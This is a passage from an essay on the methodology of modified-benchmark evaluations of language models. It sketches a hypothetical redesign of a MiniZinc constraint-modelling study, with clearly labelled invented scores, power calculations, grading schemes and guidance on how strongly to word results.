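Models change quickly. In *MGSM-Pro*, adding an irrelevant sentence and changing the numbers lowered English scores by 15.8 points for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 4.8 points for the newer Gemini 3 Pro, and both models now have successors. Providers also update models without notice while keeping the same name. Nananukul and Kejriwal therefore recorded the exact model identifier and the time of every request, and they limit their results to the versions available on those dates.

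Modified items also become less useful once researchers publish them. Pellegrino and Mauro put all their rewrites online, so a future language model could train on them and show no drop in score even if it were no better at modelling. Generating fresh versions, as *GSM-SEM* and template methods do, only partly solves this problem, because training on reworded equivalents can raise a model's scores on items it has never seen.

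Scores near 100% can hide differences between models. A rewrite that lowers a middling model's score by 12 points may lower the score of a model at 99% by less than one point, too little to notice on a few hundred items. In the medical study, all 12 models solved the same 47% of the questions, and the top four were too close to rank. Nananukul and Kejriwal recommend keeping a private set of questions, introducing new questions on a fixed schedule, and reporting separate scores for questions published after a model's training cutoff.

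An old result can still support a claim about named versions under stated conditions. It will remain true that GPT-5.2, at its default settings and with the published prompt, predicted 99.1% of CRUXEval's published outputs and 79.6% of the new ones. If an old model version is still available, researchers can use it to find out whether a result changed because of the models or the items, as the re-test of GSM-NoOp did with a 2024 version of GPT-4o.

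A study's lessons about method stay relevant longer than its scores. For example, a filter like the one in *GSM-SEM* could inflate the drop in scores for future models.

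## Redesigning the constraint-programming study and wording its claim

Pellegrino and Mauro's study is small enough to redesign in full. The redesign here is hypothetical and its scores are invented. It keeps the original task, in which a language model turns an English description into a MiniZinc constraint model, but changes most of the rest.

### The claim and the problems

Researchers would first write down a claim, such as "Language model M writes correct constraint models less often when published problems are given a new setting than when they are only paraphrased." Similar accuracy on both versions would count against this claim. A claim that M memorised the original problems would need separate evidence.

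Much larger pools of problems than the original 11 are now available. *CP-SynC* uses 100, and *DCP-Bench-Open* (Michailidis, Tsouros and Guns, 2025) contains 164. Of the 164, 39 come from CSPLib, 80 from a collection by Håkan Kjellerstrand, and the rest from a university course, a software library and a set of operations research problems. Each problem has a reference constraint model, so a program can check answers. The redesigned study uses 150 of the 164, drawn at random within each source. Michailidis and colleagues took Kjellerstrand's problems, which make up nearly half the pool, in alphabetical order, so the redesigned study should also report the drop for each source.

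Some original problems need correcting first. Michailidis and colleagues found underspecified descriptions in an earlier version of their benchmark, as well as reference models with constraints that the descriptions did not imply, and corrected both by hand. A corrected description no longer exactly matches the text that a language model may have memorised. In the redesigned study, the researchers therefore keep the published wording wherever it is sound and add only what is missing, such as the demand for each type of car. They report the drop with and without the corrected problems.

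### Four conditions and a paraphrase

The original study never tested a distractor without a new context, which leaves a gap in the results (correct constraint models out of 33):

| | No distractor | Distractor |
|---|---|---|
| Original context | 30 | ? |
| New context | 22 | 10 |

If the missing number were 30, the distractors would reduce the number of correct answers only in a new context. If it were 18, the two effects would add up, with the new context reducing the number of correct answers by eight and the distractors reducing it by 12. If it were 10, the new context would make no difference once a description contained a distractor.

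The redesigned study fills the gap. Suppose that M's accuracy is as follows:

| | No distractor | Distractor | Effect of the distractor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original context | 90% | 70% | 20 points |
| New context | 80% | 50% | 30 points |
| **Effect of the new context** | **10 points** | **20 points** | |

On average, the new context lowers the score by 15 points and the distractor lowers it by 25. The interaction is the difference between the distractor's two effects, 30 − 20 = 10 points. The total drop of 40 points is therefore 10 from the new context alone, 20 from the distractor alone and 10 from their interaction.

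The distractor lowers the log-odds of a correct answer by 1.35 in the original context and 1.39 in the new one, so the interaction almost disappears on this scale. It is therefore too early to conclude that the two changes make each other worse, and the researchers should claim an interaction only if it appears on both scales. An interaction is also harder to measure than the average effects. If the four scores are equally noisy and their errors are independent, its standard error is twice as large, so detecting it takes four times as many problems as detecting an average effect of the same size.

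The fourth condition increases the number of answers by a third but requires little extra writing, because nearly the same sentence works in both contexts.

A plain paraphrase of each problem would also be a useful control. If M scores 90% on the originals, 88% on the paraphrases and 80% in a new context, new wording alone explains about two of the 10 percentage points lost. If it instead scores 81% on the paraphrases, there is little reason to attribute the drop to the new context.

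### Writing the new versions

Two people, drawn from a group of six, independently write all four new versions of each problem. With only one writer, the drop might reflect that person's habits. If each writer needs an hour and a half per problem, this takes 450 hours. A team without that much time should cut conditions before problems. For example, it can leave out the distractors if its claim is about new settings.

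The distractors should be plain facts with no goal, wish, limit or demand, such as "The factory opened in 1987" for the car problem and "The workshop opened in 1987" for the knapsack problem.

A language model could write the paraphrases more cheaply. *MPMMine* (2026) prompts one with a description and its MiniZinc model, and instructs it to write a new description in different words that includes every detail of both. This makes the paraphrase less likely to lose a rule, but it may also make the text clearer than the original or reveal how an expert would model the problem. In the redesigned study, people therefore write the paraphrases from the corrected description alone and compare them with the reference model afterwards. People who haven't seen the originals then check that each version poses the same problem, and students model a sample of the versions to test whether they are equally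 hard.

### Running the models and grading the answers

Each language model answers every description five times at its default settings. Using these settings allows the study to include systems such as GPT-5.1, which Michailidis and colleagues note does not let users set the temperature.

One side demand is MiniZinc syntax, the most common source of errors in *CP-SynC*. Letting a language model revise its work up to four times after failed checks raised accuracy from 48% to 69% for Qwen3-Next and from 22% to 41% for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. The redesigned study also allows four repairs, but it gives the language model only the compiler's error messages, because reporting that a constraint model has no solution could reveal a mistake in the modelling itself.

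The other side demand is copying data. Gao, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Models Can Model, But Can't Bind*, distinguish choosing the right structure for an optimisation problem from filling in the right numbers. When they moved the numbers from the prompt to a file, accuracy on 150 problems rose from 38% to 65% for GPT-5-Nano and from 83% to 100% for Claude Opus 4.6. Accuracy did not change significantly when they added irrelevant filler to make the prompt as long as before. The redesigned study therefore puts the data in a file and, on some of the problems, tests filler of the same length as the distractors. It must use a file in every condition, because a file can also make a task harder. On problems about power lines, GPT-5's single-attempt accuracy fell from 98% to 40% with a file, mainly because it made mistakes converting units.

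A program can check most answers by running the constraint model and testing its solution against the reference model's rules. For optimisation problems, it also checks that no better solution exists. But a wrong constraint model can pass by luck. In the earlier example with two knapsacks of type A and one of type B, only three of the eight sequences that fit the total demand are right. A solver that chose among the eight at random would pass three times in eight, but it would pass on all of five such orders less than 1% of the time. Michailidis and colleagues tested some constraint models on hidden data in this way, and accuracy was significantly lower when each one had to solve every instance. Only 23 of their problems have more than one set of data, so the researchers would have to write extra data for the others.

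For the answers that fail, the researchers need to know why. Pellegrino and Mauro's two measures, "correct" and "run", can differ greatly. In a new context, GPT-4 wrote six correct constraint models, of which only two ran. The redesigned study uses three grades:

| Grade | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Right problem, working code | Solves all the hidden data | |
| Right problem, faulty code | Has every rule and the right objective, but expresses something wrongly | A demand for each type of knapsack, with the types numbered from 0 instead of 1 |
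| Wrong problem | Leaves out, adds or replaces a rule or objective | One total demand for all types |

Fixing code can move an answer from one failing grade to the other. In one experiment by Michailidis and colleagues, a round of self-checking reduced Kimi K2's code errors and timeouts from 37 to 16 but raised its modelling errors from 17 to 31. Some of the faulty code probably also contained a wrong constraint model that showed only once the code was fixed, which is another reason to allow repairs before grading.

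The graders should not know which version of a description a constraint model was written for, because they may read the model more generously when they expect it to be right. Variable names would reveal the version, so a script renames the variables and deletes all comments. Some constraints will still reveal it, such as one on interdisciplinary teams that was prompted by a distractor. Two people grade one failed answer for each description and language model. If 30% of answers fail, they will grade about 1,350 constraint models, which takes 450 hours in total if each grader spends 10 minutes per model.

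Using language models as graders would be cheaper but risky. In *CP-SynC*, five language models reviewed correct reference models and wrongly reported a flaw in 28% to 73% of cases.

### Testing for recall

None of this shows whether M remembers the originals. The redesigned study therefore adds 50 unpublished problems, each with two versions in a new context. Experts have to invent these problems and write reference models for them, so this part of the study costs the most per problem.

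| Invented scores | Original | New context | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150 published problems | 90% | 80% | 10 points |
| 50 unpublished problems | 84% | 80% | 4 points |

If a new context makes both groups harder by the same amount, the extra six-point drop on the published problems reflects lost recall. But the estimate is imprecise. Suppose M solves 14% of the published problems only in the original context and 4% only in the new one, and that these figures are 10% and 6% for the unpublished problems. With one answer per version, the standard error of the six-point difference is then 6.6 points. The study could reliably detect only a difference of about 18 points or more, and detecting a six-point difference would take about 700 problems in each group. Averaging over runs and writers would make the estimate more precise, but a study of this size could still detect only a large effect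 of recall. A reference model would provide a second comparison.

The researchers could also test for recall directly by adding a few rewrites that change a rule. If the new version of the golfers problem lets two people meet twice, and M's answer still forbids it, M may be following the original. The researchers should first check that people who have never seen the golfers problem don't make the same mistake.

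### Why 150 problems

The number of problems the study needs depends on how many the language model is likely to lose (solve only in the original version) and gain (solve only in the modified version). If it gains none, the exact paired test needs at least six losses for a significant result. The study's power is then the probability of six or more losses.

Claude 4 failed three of the 11 original problems (27%) only after they were given a new context. If that were the true rate, and no problem went from failed to solved, a study of 28 problems would have just over 80% power. If the true rate were 10%, the study would need 78 problems.

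Gains raise the number quickly, because they cancel losses and add noise. Kotawala (2026), in *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, gives an approximate formula for 80% power, which we can write as

*problems needed = 7.85 × (share lost + share gained − drop²) ÷ drop²*

| Lost | Gained | Drop | Problems needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 27% | 0% | 27 points | 28 (exact) |
| 10% | 0% | 10 points | 78 (exact) |
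| 15% | 5% | 10 points | 150 (formula) |
| 20% | 10% | 10 points | 228 (formula) |

The formula slightly underestimates how many problems the exact test needs. For a loss of 10% with no gains, it gives 71 instead of 78. With one answer per version, 150 problems are therefore slightly too few for the third row, but averaging over five runs and two writers should make up the difference.

A small pilot study is a poor guide to these numbers. Three losses in 11 problems are compatible with a true loss rate between 6% and 61%. The study would need 131 problems at the lowest rate and 12 at the highest. Researchers are also more likely to follow up a pilot that happened to find a large drop, so estimates from the pilots they follow up tend to be too high. It is safer to use enough problems to detect the smallest drop that would matter.

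Testing more language models also raises the number of problems needed. If the researchers test three models and divide the 0.05 threshold by three, they need seven losses instead of six, which takes 90 problems instead of 78. Similar problems add less information than unrelated ones, so more are needed. Kotawala compared two models on MMLU-Pro, a large multiple-choice benchmark, and found that 432 questions would be enough if all were independent. The number rose to 13,621 because the gap between the models came mainly from a few subjects. A pool of constraint problems with many variations on one puzzle would have the same weakness.

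Power calculators can also mislead. Comparing two models that score 65% and 60%, with a correlation of 0.3 between their answers, requires 1,028 questions. Kotawala shows that a user who takes the figure for unpaired data from either of two popular calculators or a textbook formula, then adjusts it for pairing in the most obvious way, gets 515.

### How the design compares with current practice

According to the review by Bean and colleagues, few published benchmarks take this much care. They searched 46,114 papers from leading machine learning and language processing conferences and found 2,189 whose titles or abstracts mentioned benchmarks and language models. They used GPT-4o mini to reduce these to 522, and 29 experts chose and reviewed the final 445. Two experts reviewed 46 of the papers and agreed moderately (average kappa of 0.52), so the percentages are approximate.

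Nearly every paper had at least one weakness. Most (78%) defined what they meant to measure, but almost half of those definitions were contested, so about 41% of benchmarks had a widely accepted definition. Fewer than 10% used complete real-world tasks. About 12% took all their items from easily available data, and only 17% used any random sampling. Only 53% gave evidence that the benchmark measured what it was meant to.

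Bean and colleagues make eight recommendations, all of which apply to the redesigned study:

| Recommendation | In the redesigned study |
|---|---|
| Define the phenomenon | State what makes a constraint model correct, and keep robustness and recall apart |
| Measure only the phenomenon | Allow syntax repairs and put the data in a file |
| Construct a representative dataset | Draw problems at random within each source |
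| Acknowledge the limitations of reused data | List every correction to a published description |
| Prepare for contamination | Keep 50 problems unpublished |
| Use statistical methods | Plan the sample and report uncertainty for every drop |
| Analyse the errors | Separate faulty code from wrong problems |
| Justify construct validity | Compare the descriptions with requests from real clients |

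Two pieces of their more detailed advice fit less well. They prefer new data to reused data, but a modified-benchmark study has to reuse published items because it measures how much performance drops from those items to the modified ones. They also ask researchers to describe the demographics of human raters. Demographics matter for judgements about harm or bias, but experience with MiniZinc matters more for grading constraint models.

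The last row shows the redesigned study's weakest point. The study still uses library descriptions, so even a perfect result would be weak evidence of how well language models handle a client's email. Bean, Hafner and colleagues call contamination "basically inevitable" in *When high scores don’t mean high intelligence*, which is blunter than the review's wording.

### Releasing every answer

The researchers should publish the result of every attempt, not just averages. For three language models, this would be a file of 22,500 rows, with columns for the problem, version, writer, language model, run, answer and grade. Publishing it takes almost no extra work once the study is finished. Without such a file for GSM-Symbolic, Ivanova and colleagues could not run a paired test, and Długosz and colleagues had to run 20 models again. Pellegrino and Mauro published their results for each problem,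 so a reader can recalculate the drop after leaving out the doubtful rewrites. *Evaluating Ukrainian Grammatical Competence in Language Models* (2026) is a good recent example, with raw scores for every test item and all 19 models.

In *Position*, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue that many faults in a benchmark cannot be detected without results for individual questions. They analysed 1,000 questions meant to test simple deduction, such as working out what a wolf named Emily is afraid of. The questions fell into three groups according to which models got them right, and these groups largely matched the correct answer (sheep, mouse, cat or wolf). Some models may therefore have scored well partly because they favoured certain animals, which an average score would not have shown. Jiang and colleagues have also started OpenEval, a public collection of more than eight million individual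 results from 64 datasets.

The main objection to publishing test items is that it makes contamination more likely. Jiang and colleagues reply that secrecy favours the companies that hold the data, and that openness helps others detect contamination. That is a reasonable defence for items already public, but it doesn't help with the 50 unpublished problems, which stop being useful as a test once a developer trains on them. For those, the researchers can release the scores and withhold the texts, so that others can check the statistics. Others still couldn't check whether the problems are valid, so at least one outside expert should read them.

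### Wording the result

The table lists possible results and the strongest wording each supports. The wording from the fourth row on applies only if the drop is larger than chance would explain and the rewrites have passed the checks in the third row.

| Result | Strongest wording |
|---|---|
| Lower scores, with no test of chance and no check of the rewrites | "Scores fell on these rewrites." |
| The drop exceeds chance | "M is less accurate on rewrites like these." |
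| Independent readers also find the rewrites equivalent, and people solve both versions equally often | "These changes lower M's accuracy without making the problems harder for people." |
| A paraphrase lowers accuracy about as much as a new context | "M is sensitive to wording." |
| A new context lowers accuracy clearly more than a paraphrase | "M has more trouble with these problems in a new setting." |
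| Irrelevant facts lower accuracy, but filler of the same length does not | "Irrelevant facts distract M." |
| Faulty code becomes more common, but wrong problems do not | "M makes more coding errors on the rewrites." |
| The drop is clearly larger on published problems than on equally difficult unpublished ones, and larger than a reference model's | "Recall explains part of the original score." |
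| No drop, and the data rule out one of more than three points | "Any drop on these rewrites is probably under three points." |

The last result would not show that M is free of contamination.

By this standard, Pellegrino and Mauro's results support the claim that three language models wrote fewer correct constraint models for these rewrites of 11 problems than for the originals. Pellegrino and Mauro can add that Claude 4's drop on the rewrites with a new context and a distractor exceeds chance, but they can't conclude that the language models' understanding is shallow.

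*NLData2Opt* (2026), a benchmark that adds misleading attributes to the data for optimisation problems, limits its claims well. It acknowledges that contamination is still possible even though the new tasks differ substantially from the originals, and it restricts its conclusions to the problem types, data changes and modelling language it tested.

Someone reading a published study can judge it fairly quickly by asking:

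- Does the claim name the models, the problems, the changes and the conditions of the test?
- Do the rewrites printed in the paper allow a second answer?
- Did people who had not seen the originals solve the rewrites, and how often did they succeed?
- Did the researchers test each change separately?
- Did the graders know which version they were grading?
- How many different problems are there, regardless of the number of answers?
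- Did the researchers rewrite every problem, or only those that the model had solved?
- If the claim mentions memorisation, is there a reference model or a set of unpublished problems?
- Can readers download the individual results?
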